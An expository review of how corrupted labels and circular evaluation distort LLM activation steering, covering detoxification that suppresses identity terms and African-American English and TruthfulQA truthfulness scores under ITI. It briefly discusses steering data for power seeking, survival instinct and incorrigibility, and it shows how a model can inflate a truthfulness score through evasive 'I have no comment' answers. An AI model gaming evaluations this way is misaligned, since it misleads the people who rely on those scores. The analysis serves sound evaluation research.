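*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of how bad training data affects steering. The researchers tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, on six behaviors, including power seeking, wealth seeking and a survival instinct. Each behavior had 1,000 pairs of answers, one showing the behavior and one not. The researchers corrupted up to 40% of 800 pairs, computed a steering vector from those 800 as a difference of means, and tested it on the other 200. They measured how much the model favored the answer that shows the behavior, averaged over three runs.

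They corrupted the data in three ways:

- Replacing pairs with random strings of characters had little effect on steering. The vector became shorter and hardly changed direction.
- Swapping the two answers within a pair did clear damage for most behaviors once it affected more than 20% of the pairs. Here too the direction barely changed, but the vector shrank much more.
- Replacing pairs with pairs for another behavior turned the vector toward that behavior and often made the model show it.

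The results for swapped answers fit the formula for random errors. Swapping a fifth of the pairs should leave 60% of the vector's length, and swapping two fifths should leave 20%. Anderson and colleagues set the steering strength with the clean vector and kept it fixed, so their scores include the full effect of the shrinkage. They note that swapped labels would barely affect steering if one could adjust the strength afterwards.

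Systematic labeler errors act more like pairs for another behavior, since both shift the vector in a consistent direction. Van Rooyen and colleagues' analysis also covers this case: if a share σ of the data comes from elsewhere, the result is (1 − σ) times the original vector plus σ times the other. One of the experiments mixed pairs about incorrigibility (resisting correction) into data on cooperating with other AI systems. The two clean vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.67, so they pointed in largely opposite directions. If they were equally long, replacing 30% of the cooperation pairs would turn the cooperation vector by about 24 degrees and cut its length almost in half. In the Llama model, steering became worse at producing cooperation and moved the model toward incorrigibility. In the Mistral and OLMo models, cooperation suffered similarly but incorrigibility did not increase, an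 exception to the general pattern.

When the two behaviors were similar, the damage was smaller and less consistent. For example, the vectors for power-seeking and for cooperating with other AI systems had a cosine similarity of 0.80, and adding power-seeking data to the cooperation data did little harm to the intended behavior. Some mixtures of similar behaviors improved the intended behavior. The injected behavior still became more common.

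Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering is mostly robust while no more than 10% to 20% of the data is corrupt. This is reassuring about random mistakes but is little evidence about circular evaluation. Their test questions had correct answers, so a vector that had turned too far scored worse. If the scorer has the same errors as the labels, the turn can raise the score. They could also see the side effect because they had separate questions for the injected behavior, whereas a toxicity score includes no separate test for group mentions. A test of general knowledge would not have helped, because corruption made little difference on 100 questions from many subjects.

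Using 8,068 training pairs instead of 800 made the results vary less from run to run, but the corruption did about as much damage. This matches the prediction from the derivations that a larger sample reduces only the sampling noise.

The researchers had more success with the Lee–Valiant estimator, a form of averaging that gives less weight to points far from the center of the data. It almost restored the clean result when up to 30% of the pairs contained random strings, and when answers were swapped in all but the most corrupted data. Several other robust estimators performed about as well as the ordinary average. When the injected behavior resembled the intended one, even Lee–Valiant sometimes made things worse, because it treated good examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to the injected direction. Harmless sentences about gay people probably lie close to homophobic comments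 in activation space, so relying on such an estimator to find them would be unwise.

In an experiment on toxicity, Uppaal and colleagues deliberately swapped labels in their pairs and found that their method worked almost as well with half of the pairs mislabeled. With that many labels swapped, a difference of means would be close to zero, because the swapped pairs would cancel the others. Their method instead finds the directions along which the differences within pairs are large, and reversing a difference's sign doesn't change its size. The method removes these directions from the model's weights rather than steering with them, but a similar calculation could supply a steering direction. The sign of that direction would have to come from elsewhere, and differences in topic would still be a problem.

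*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) trains a classifier to decide how strongly to steer at each point, and tests detoxification on Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters after adding increasing amounts of random noise to the classifier's training activations. At high noise levels the classifier always gave a value near 0.5, so the method behaved like ordinary steering at half strength. The noise again weakened the steering without changing its direction. A classifier trained on labels that confuse group mentions with toxicity could instead learn to steer hardest whenever a group is mentioned.

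### The best of many settings looks too good

Choosing the layer and strength with the best score also adds a false gain. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each measured toxicity rate differs from the true rate by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the true rate, so the chosen setting will look about 3.7 points better than it is.

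The expected error would be 2.5 points with six settings, the number of strengths that Im and Li compared for each vector, and 5 points with 100 settings. These are upper estimates for most real studies, because researchers usually test all settings on the same prompts, so the settings share some of the noise. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of 0.75, the expected error for 20 settings falls by half, to 1.9 points.

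New prompts remove the noise from the old prompts and continuations, but not the scorer's own errors. If the noise and the errors each account for half of the variance in the independent case, the chosen setting will still score about 1.9 points too high on a new test set.

Corrections for multiple comparisons have the same limit. They make a lucky result less likely, but they can't rule out that a method suits toxic-bert in particular. Makarov applied one across 54 tests of more elaborate steering methods. The most successful method sorts activations into 32 clusters and steers each token mainly according to the nearest clusters. At strength 3, its output scored 37–39% lower for toxicity on toxic-bert than output steered with the difference of means on Gemma, and 51–61% lower on Granite. The advantage on Granite also appeared with both the tweet and ToxiGen classifiers, but on Gemma it appeared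 only with the tweet classifier.

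## Checking a detoxification result: identity terms and dialect

The best evidence on how circular scoring affects detoxification dates from 2021. Welbl and colleagues found that human raters judged a language model's output less toxic after detoxification, but most of the text that still scored high for toxicity after strong detoxification was harmless. Some of their models also became worse at modeling text about minorities and text in African-American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports similar losses, including with a method that steers activations. Researchers have run very few such tests on the steering vectors they use today.

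### How an identity term becomes a sign of toxicity

Dixon and colleagues traced the high score of "I am a gay man" to the classifier's training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and the classifier had too few non-toxic examples to learn when the word was harmless.

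As a remedy, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences built from templates, such as "I hate all" followed by an identity term, and compared each term's false positive rate with the overall rate. The sum of these differences over all terms fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it. The classifier performed about as well as before on ordinary comments, but most of the disparity remained.

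Newer datasets have the same imbalance. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), 47% of the human-rated examples are toxic, compared with 75% of those about Black people and 33% of those about Native Americans. Examples about Black people are therefore about 3.3 times as common in the toxic class as in the non-toxic class.

### Why classifiers flag African-American English

Text in African-American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, can get a high toxicity score without naming any group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although AAE speakers understand the first as harmless.

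They studied two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had rated, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. In the first collection, the estimated probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on these labels wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9% of tweets in white-aligned English, the variety typical of white users. A classifier trained on the second collection wrongly called 26% of AAE tweets abusive, against 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same kind of bias with all five Twitter datasets they examined in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*.

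Those false positive rates are calculated by treating the crowdworkers' labels as correct, but the labels can be unreliable. Sap and colleagues had workers rate 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the text, while others also saw a note on the tweet's likely dialect or the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), the average answer to whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either note. Many labels evidently depended on what the workers knew about the author. The lower figure isn't necessarily right, because workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three-quarters of them were white.

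Identity terms and dialect therefore need different corrections. The identity-term error comes largely from a real correlation, since people who abuse gay people tend to use the word "gay". Balancing the data reduces this error, but it cannot fix wrong labels, which cause at least part of the dialect error. Both causes often contribute. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a follow-up from Jigsaw, lists three possible sources of identity bias: who posts the comments, who labels them, and how researchers choose which ones to label.

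### What later classifiers fixed

Jigsaw moved Perspective to a new model in 2022 and reported that it handled several languages and deliberately disguised words better. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested the new version and found that it still rated all 18 of their harmless sentences with swear words as toxic. They wrote their test sentences to expose weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how often Perspective makes this error in ordinary text.

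The identity-term error persists in other classifiers too. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) compared models on test sentences that named different groups. Every model gave higher scores to sentences that named gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower scores to those that named women or disabled people. The largest bias, up to 33.9% for Black people, came from a model trained specifically to reduce bias.

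Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review results from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. Four models, two of them commercial services, handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights". The good result on swearing need not contradict the one for Perspective, because HateCheck tests for hate, and a sentence can be rude without being hateful. A scorer built to detect hate may therefore avoid a toxicity scorer's errors on harmless swearing but share its errors on reclaimed slurs.

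Current safety systems make similar mistakes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited training-data filters and guardrails for deployed models and found that they flagged mentions of Black women and queer identities that human annotators would have kept.

### Three ways to detoxify one model

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind started with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They compared three methods, alone and in combination.

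- **Training-data filtering.** They removed documents whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22% of the documents remained.
- **Output filtering.** The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt. A separate classifier based on BERT, a small language model, scored them, and the system returned the first one below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none was. The researchers chose a separate classifier so that Perspective would not both filter and score. However, they trained it on Civil Comments, a Jigsaw dataset, so the two were not fully independent.
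- **Plug-and-play language models (PPLM).** This is the only one of the three that steers activations. It uses a linear toxicity classifier, trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition, that reads the model's final layer. For each new token, PPLM computes how to change the activations so that this classifier's toxicity score falls while the model's prediction stays close to the original. It repeats the adjustment 15 times before the model writes the token.

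PPLM computes a new adjustment for every token instead of using a fixed steering vector. A linear classifier guides these adjustments, so the method is closely related to steering along a probe's weights.

The first two columns of numbers below give the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, as measured by Perspective. The last column gives the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings of the texts, which is 1 if the two orders match.

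| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Training-data filtering at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Output filtering | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Both kinds of filtering | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

According to Perspective's scores, the combined methods had nearly eliminated toxicity for non-toxic prompts. Because the classifier had known errors, the researchers asked whether improvements at such low levels were still meaningful, and they used human raters to check.

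### What the human raters found

The 49 raters judged 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters per text. High scores had become rare, so the researchers oversampled high-scoring texts and weighted the results to compensate.

Human raters found less toxicity under every method, and their average ratings mostly ranked the methods as Perspective's scores did. The gain was therefore partly real, even for training-data filtering, where Perspective had both selected the data and scored the result, so a circular evaluation can still identify a method that works.

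Perspective's scores matched human ratings less well among the highest-scoring continuations. After strong detoxification, people considered most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For toxic prompts, the correlation between the two sets of ratings in this score range was 0.65 for the original model and 0.13 after the strictest training-data filtering. The raters used a slightly adapted version of Perspective's own rating instructions, so a different definition of toxicity is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

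Some of these false positives had nothing to do with identity, such as a description of a Belgian-style ale (scored 0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95). But identity terms appeared far too often. Among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" was 4.1% for the original model and 30.2% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

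The share of flagged outputs containing "gay" can rise without the filtered model writing more about gay people. If filtering reduced the number of flagged outputs from 1,000 to 100, for example, the number containing "gay" would have fallen from 41 to 30, and the rest from 959 to 70. Some of these outputs were also harmful. In a rough check of 50 random continuations, one of the researchers judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

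These results show that circular scoring can misdirect researchers as well as inflate their gains. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic and the scorer wrongly flags another 30. If detoxification leaves 10 toxic outputs and the same 30 false positives, the measured rate falls from 13% to 4%. This 69% reduction understates the true 90% drop in toxicity, but three-quarters of the outputs still flagged are harmless. A researcher who keeps pushing the score down can therefore get most of the remaining improvement by removing harmless text, much of it about the groups the scorer associates with toxicity.

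It is less clear how far this applies to steering. Under PPLM alone, Perspective's scores matched the human ratings better than they did for the original model. PPLM also lowered the scores least, so more real toxicity remained for Perspective to detect. With PPLM added to both kinds of filtering, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.49, but only three of the rated texts were in the top band. The study therefore provides little evidence about false positives after strong steering, and its 30.2% figure comes from training-data filtering.

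### Which texts the filtered models handled worse

Welbl and colleagues also measured coverage, which is how well each model predicted existing text about or by different groups. They used the loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A higher loss means that the model assigns the text a lower probability.

The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Training-data filtering raised both losses, but more for the sentences about women. The original model had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans, 3.46 against 3.68, but filtering raised the loss for Hispanic Americans the most of the four ethnic groups tested. The loss was already higher on AAE tweets than on tweets in white-aligned English, 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

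Some of the damage probably came from training on less data. The most strictly filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would help separate the effect of having less data from the effect of which documents were kept, because any cut in the data may harm predictions for a rare dialect more than for common ones. A filter can also suppress a whole topic while barely changing the loss per token, so even a small increase in loss would not have proved that coverage was intact.

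The researchers also used tweets in each dialect as prompts. Perspective gave the original model's text an average toxicity probability of 0.72 after AAE tweets and 0.59 after white-aligned ones. After filtering, the probabilities were 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters saw little difference between the dialects, with average toxicity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.11 and 0.10 for the original model and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one. With only 100 texts in each group, the raters could have missed a modest difference, but their ratings do not support the gap in Perspective's scores.

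### The effect of PPLM on tweets about minorities

Xu and colleagues tested coverage under PPLM itself. They detoxified GPT-2 medium with PPLM and three other methods, all trained on Civil Comments, and measured the detoxified model's perplexity on non-toxic tweets written by people. A higher perplexity here means that the model has become less likely to write such tweets, which is not what it means in the usual fluency check.

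Under PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on ordinary tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets with minority identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim". The researchers had used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the identity-term set, which probably removed many harmless ones that classifiers tend to score as toxic. The real effect on harmless tweets about minorities may therefore be larger. But the two sets were not matched in topic or style, so some of the difference may have other causes.

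The dialect comparison is cleaner, because each AAE tweet had a white-aligned English version with the same meaning. Perplexity again rose more on the AAE versions, and stronger detoxification widened the gap for every method tested. The gap was largest with GeDi, which combines the model's output probabilities with those of a second model instead of editing activations. Perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest setting.

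Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the detoxified text less toxic, but its quality was lower after AAE prompts than after white-aligned ones. The biggest drop was in how well the text stayed on topic, and it affected all the methods.

Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to correlations in the toxicity data between the toxic label and both AAE and identity terms. They note that quite different methods had the same problem and expect it in other techniques that learn from such data.

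### Would a difference of means do the same?

The risk for a difference of means depends heavily on the data. Dixon and colleagues list how often 13 identity terms occur in their Wikipedia comments. Summing their figures shows that at most about 6% of toxic comments contain one of these terms, compared with about 2% of non-toxic comments. In the previous section's simple model of a steering vector, the component for mentioning a group would then be about 0.04. This component turns the vector by only about 2 degrees if the directions for toxicity and for mentioning a group are perpendicular and equally long.

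A classifier can learn a much stronger association between "gay" and toxicity than a difference of means can from the same comments. A difference of means weights a feature by how much more common it is in one class, and "gay" is rare in both. A classifier gives weight to features that predict the label, and by the estimate above, a comment containing "gay" is toxic more than half the time. PPLM, which steers with a classifier, may therefore avoid identity terms more than a difference of means from a general pool of comments would. This is a calculation from word counts, and nobody has confirmed it by measuring how such a vector affects coverage.

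The calculation is not reassuring for narrower datasets. If the toxic class consists of hate speech, nearly all of its texts are about a group, and the component for group mentions is large unless the non-toxic class mentions groups equally often. This may be why the identity-hate vector in *DAPI* lowered the probability of "gays" and "lesbians". The component for dialect could also be large in a vector computed from tweets like the ones Sap and colleagues studied, where AAE and the offensive label were closely associated.

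### Few tests of current steering vectors

No published study appears to measure whether a detoxification vector makes a model avoid identity terms or AAE, though work from 2025 and 2026 comes close.

Recent detoxification studies mostly check the quality of the text instead. In *CausalDetox*, Wang and colleagues measure toxicity, perplexity and fluency, and mention the censoring of marginalized voices only as an ethical risk. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also checks how varied the wording is. Its method kept the variety close to that of the original models, while contrastive activation addition, a standard difference-of-means method, reduced it on two of them. The paper also warns that biased training pairs may reinforce biases. Neither perplexity nor variety of wording would reveal a loss of coverage.

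Broader tests of side effects include social bias, which is a separate matter. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that on Qwen-2.5-7B, steering that reduced implicit bias could increase explicit bias. A model that never mentions a group might score well on tests of both.

*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) examined questions about human rights, which models often answered evasively, depending on the group in question. Deliberately steering Mistral-7B-Instruct to ignore group identity reduced the evasion, averaged over all groups. Steering along such a direction can therefore change how a model treats different groups, in this case for the better. A toxicity vector with a group-identity component could have the same effect by accident, along with others that a toxicity score does not measure.

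*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), the closest recent work on dialect, tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that all of them tended to prefer standard English continuations, even after text in AAE. The paper computed a difference of means from 7,000 pairs of tweets, each an AAE original and its standard English translation, and added it at four layers. This made the models more likely to continue in the dialect of the prompt. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative, and the models largely kept their fluency in standard English.

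That result makes it more plausible that detoxification accidentally reduces AAE. If adding a dialect vector makes a model more likely to write AAE, a toxicity vector that points partly the opposite way could make it less likely to. Measuring dialect preference in the same way with and without detoxification could test for this. The comparison with the unsteered model is essential because these models already favor standard English without steering.

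## Checking a truthfulness result: inference-time intervention and GPT-judge

Inference-time intervention (ITI) is the best-known attempt to make a language model more truthful by steering. In 2023, its developers reported that it raised the share of true answers given by Alpaca, an early instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA model, from 32.7% to 66.6%. The steering vectors and GPT-judge, which scored the answers, both drew on reference answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Part of the gain is very likely real, because several good checks support it. But the gain is much smaller on multiple-choice questions, and both the vectors and the judge could have learned that true answers on TruthfulQA tend to sound negative.

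### From reference answers to steering vectors

Each question in TruthfulQA has several true and several false reference answers. One question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A true reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, a common misconception.

ITI turns the reference answers into steering vectors in five steps:

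1. The developers paired questions with reference answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs labeled true or false. The labelers are therefore the benchmark's authors, who wrote the answers.
2. They ran every pair through the model and recorded the activation of each attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads.
3. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true pairs from false ones, and they ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy on pairs kept out of training.
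4. For the highest-ranked heads, typically 48, they computed the difference of means between true and false pairs.
5. During generation, ITI changes the activation h of each selected head to h + ασθ. Here θ is the difference of means scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, so the steering strength α counts standard deviations.

The labels determine both which heads ITI steers and the direction in which it steers them. If the true answers share a style, a head that responds to that style can rank highly, and its difference of means will point toward the style.

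### What GPT-judge learned from the same benchmark

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced GPT-judge in *TruthfulQA*, the same paper that introduced the benchmark. They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on about 22,400 answers labeled true or false. Around 6,900 of these were their own reference answers. Language models wrote the other 15,500 or so, and people rated them. The authors did the rating for the paper's results themselves.

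GPT-judge therefore did not label ITI's steering data, but the two overlap in their human labels. The same small group of people decided what counts as true for both, and nearly a third of the judge's training examples come from the reference answers that ITI also used. Makarov's detoxification run had the same kind of overlap, but TruthfulQA is far smaller than the Jigsaw data, and far fewer people labeled it.

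Lin and colleagues trained the final judge on every question in the benchmark, because it only had to rate answers to those questions. This limits what ITI's results on held-out questions can show. Those questions were kept out of the steering data, but the judge had already been trained on their reference answers.

Outright mistakes in the labels seem rare. An outside reader who saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with the authors on 7%, and the authors suspect that some of those disagreements were the reader's errors. The authors' labeling conventions probably matter more, because steering can learn them along with the facts. For instance, the authors count a refusal to answer as true, and claims that hold only within a belief system, such as astrology, as false.

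The judge's accuracy is good but uneven. To test it on unfamiliar models, Lin and colleagues trained versions without answers from one model family, then compared their labels for that family with human ratings. Agreement was 91% to 96% for the largest model in each family, but only 83% for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 80% for GPT-3 with a prompt that produced long answers. Many errors cancel out, so the percentage of answers the judge labeled true was always within about five points of the human figure. ITI's gains are several times larger than that. But none of those models was steered, and the judge might make more errors on text from a method that optimizes for TruthfulQA-style answers.

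GPT-judge has a known tendency to mark long, qualified answers as false. For example, it marked as false a correct explanation that Earth's gravity reaches the International Space Station but the station's path cancels out the effect. Steering that made a model's answers shorter and blunter could therefore raise the judged truth rate without making the answers any truer.

### A large gain on one measure and a small one on the other

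The ITI paper also reports multiple-choice accuracy, which does not use GPT-judge. The LLaMA-7B figures below are for steering vectors learned from 5% of the questions, about 40.

| Model | Judged true, unsteered | Judged true, with ITI | Multiple choice, unsteered | Multiple choice, with ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 49.1% | 25.7% | 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 27.8% | 31.9% |

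On LLaMA-7B, judged truth rose by 17.5 points and multiple-choice accuracy by 0.2 points. On Alpaca, the gains were 33.9 and 4.1 points. ITI would produce this pattern if it mostly raised GPT-judge's scores without making answers more truthful. But the two measures can also differ when the judge scores answers correctly.

In this multiple-choice test, the researcher calculates the probability the model gives each reference answer, without showing it a list of options, and counts the question as correct if the true answer is the most probable. Suppose an unsteered model gives a false reference answer a probability of 10% and the true one 1%. Steering lowers the false answer to 4%, raises the true one to 2%, and raises a differently worded true answer to 12%. The model now writes that third answer, which any fair judge will rate true. The multiple-choice test still counts the question as wrong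 because the false reference answer is more probable than the true one.

Answer length can add to the difference. Some studies, including *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, sum the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens without adjusting for length. Each extra token lowers the total, so this method penalizes TruthfulQA's true answers, which tend to be slightly longer than the false ones.

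Requiring the true answer to come first also hides partial progress. A second multiple-choice measure, MC2, divides the total probability of the true reference answers by the total for all reference answers, true and false. *REAL* (2025), which proposes a different way of choosing attention heads, reran ITI with about 40% of the questions as training data. On LLaMA-7B, the stricter measure rose by 2.0 points, from 25.5% to 27.4%, and MC2 rose by 4.1 points, from 40.5% to 44.6%. Using more training questions may therefore also help, although both gains are well below the 17.5-point gain in judged truth.

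The best steering strength may also differ between judged truth and multiple-choice accuracy. In *REAL*'s tests of ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy on the stricter multiple-choice measure peaked at 35.2% at a strength of 10 and fell to 26.1% at a strength of 20, below the unsteered model's 28.5%. A researcher who chooses the strength by judged truth could easily exceed the one that gives the highest multiple-choice accuracy.

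Multiple choice is not an independent check either, because its options are the same kind of reference answers used to build the steering vectors. A vector that captured only the style of the true answers should raise their probability relative to the false ones, and so raise multiple-choice accuracy. The nearly flat result on LLaMA-7B is therefore some evidence that ITI did not mainly copy that style. ITI may still have changed the model's free-form answers in some other way that raises their GPT-judge scores.

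### Answering "I have no comment"

A model can get a perfect truthfulness score on TruthfulQA by answering "I have no comment" to every question. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so evasive answers and irrelevant truths also pass. This is a reasonable standard for not misleading people, but a steering method can score well on it by making the model evasive. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to decide whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raises.

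The results in TruthfulQA show how much it matters to rate answers for informativeness as well as truth. People rated these answers, and no steering was involved. Under the default prompt, the largest GPT-3 model answered 20.4% of the questions truthfully, and a prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised this to 58.1%. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from answers that told the reader little or nothing.

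Steering studies usually combine the two ratings into a true\*informative score. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) defines it, following the ITI paper, as the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. This is not the percentage of answers that are both. If T is the share of true answers, I is the share of informative ones and every uninformative answer counts as true, then

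share that is true and informative = T + I − 1,

and the product TI is higher than this by (1 − T)(1 − I). For GPT-3 with the truthful prompt, T was 58.1% and I was 63.3%. The product is 36.8%, but the formula gives 21.4%, exactly the share that human raters found. By the product, the prompt improved the model by about 17 points. By the actual share, it improved it by three.

The error is small for ITI. On Vicuna, another chat model built on LLaMA, ITI reached 88.6% true answers and a true\*informative score of 74.0%. Dividing the score by the true rate gives 83.5% informative answers, so about one answer in six was uninformative. If the judge rated all of those as true, 72.1% of the answers were both true and informative, about two points below the score. The 88.6% figure is much more misleading, because it could include up to 16.5 points of answers like "I have no comment".

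By the same arithmetic, evasion can account for only about two of the 34 points by which Alpaca's judged truth rose. Its true\*informative score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, which means that about 98% of its steered answers were judged informative. However, the informativeness judge is strongly biased toward calling long answers informative, so it may miss a wordy evasion.

The steering data also includes evasive answers, because some of TruthfulQA's true reference answers decline to answer the question. ITI's vectors could therefore point partly toward declining, which GPT-judge would score as true. *A mini-project for the Neel Nanda MATS track*, a 20-hour student project from 2025, tested this by changing the weight of these answers in the average of the true class. Leaving them out made almost no difference on 790 questions. The share of false, informative answers changed by 0.1 points, and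 the share of true, informative answers fell by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Counting them ten times reduced false answers by 2.7 points but did not increase the share of true, informative answers. The evasive reference answers therefore do not seem to cause much of the effect of the normal version of ITI.

Human raters who follow TruthfulQA's rules would not catch this problem, because they too would count "I have no comment" as true. An evaluator should report the percentage of answers that are both true and informative, counted answer by answer, next to the percentage that are true.

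### What ITI's developers ruled out

The ITI paper includes more checks than most of the detoxification studies covered above. The developers used cross-validation, dividing the questions into parts and testing each part with steering vectors learned from the others. The model therefore could not score higher by reproducing reference answers used to learn those vectors.

They also steered the same kind of heads along random directions, which did not produce a comparable gain. This rules out the explanation that any disturbance stops the model from repeating misconceptions, for example by making it incoherent. The comparison is little help in detecting errors in the labels, because a random direction contains neither the labels' information about truth nor their biases.

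As a check on GPT-judge, people rated a sample of answers without knowing which came from the steered model. Compared with them, GPT-judge slightly overrated truthfulness, but no more for ITI than for the unsteered model. An error that steering does not change cancels out when the gain is calculated. This is the paper's strongest evidence against the idea that ITI's gain consists of the judge's mistakes, though a modest sample could miss a bias of a few points.

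Finally, the developers tested vectors learned from TruthfulQA on three other question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, and accuracy rose slightly on all three. Neither GPT-judge nor TruthfulQA's creators helped decide which answers were right, so the overlap doesn't affect these gains. The gains are also much smaller than those on TruthfulQA, as one would expect if the vectors are partly specific to that benchmark.

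Lin and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They intended TruthfulQA only as a test, with none of its examples used in training or prompts, and suspected that showing a model examples would make it look more truthful than it is on real-world tasks. ITI does not train the model's weights, but it uses the benchmark's answers in a way Lin and colleagues advised against.

### True answers on TruthfulQA look different

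Human raters and held-out questions cannot reveal a bias in the questions themselves. Because TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, the right reply is often "no". In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the 790 pairs of one true and one false answer in the benchmark's newest version. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

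They then trained a logistic regression on six features of style:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are
- how varied its vocabulary is

Without access to the questions, the classifier labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the two negation features lowered its accuracy to 58.2%. These accuracies were measured on answers that were not in the classifier's training data.

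A truth probe's accuracy on this data therefore has to exceed about 69% to show that the probe detects anything beyond style. ITI used the older version of the data, which has several reference answers per question, so the exact threshold for its probes may differ.

The simple model from the section on labeling errors gives a rough estimate of the damage to the difference of means. The vector's component for an opening negation is 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19. If the labels are correct and the directions for truth and negation are perpendicular and equally long, this component turns the vector about 11 degrees away from the truth direction. If the scorer has the same weights, less than 4% of the gain would come from negation.

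That estimate is probably too low for ITI, because ITI first selects heads by how well their probes predict the label. With equal numbers of true and false answers, an answer that opens with a negation is true about 81% of the time. A head that detects negation can therefore rank higher than one unrelated to the label. The direction for negation could be longer than the direction for truth in the chosen heads, though nobody appears to have measured this.

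### The flipped-cue test

Namjoo and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA depend on these features. They had a language model write new questions about misconceptions, with answers that reverse the usual style. The false answers open with a negation, use hedges and are 13–18 words long, while the true answers are plain positive statements of 7–10 words. A second language model checked the facts, and then the researchers did, which left 131 pairs. They also made a natural set of 131 pairs on neutral topics, telling the model not to think about style.

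They tested nine language and text-embedding models, training a logistic regression on each one's internal representation of TruthfulQA answers. This is close to what ITI does with each attention head. They then used the classifier to pick the true answer in each new pair. They repeated the training on a cleaned subset of TruthfulQA, without the pairs that most reinforced the style cues. The table shows the five models for which cleaning made a statistically significant difference on the flipped set.

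| Model | Flipped set, full training data | Flipped set, cleaned | Natural set, full training data | Natural set, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |

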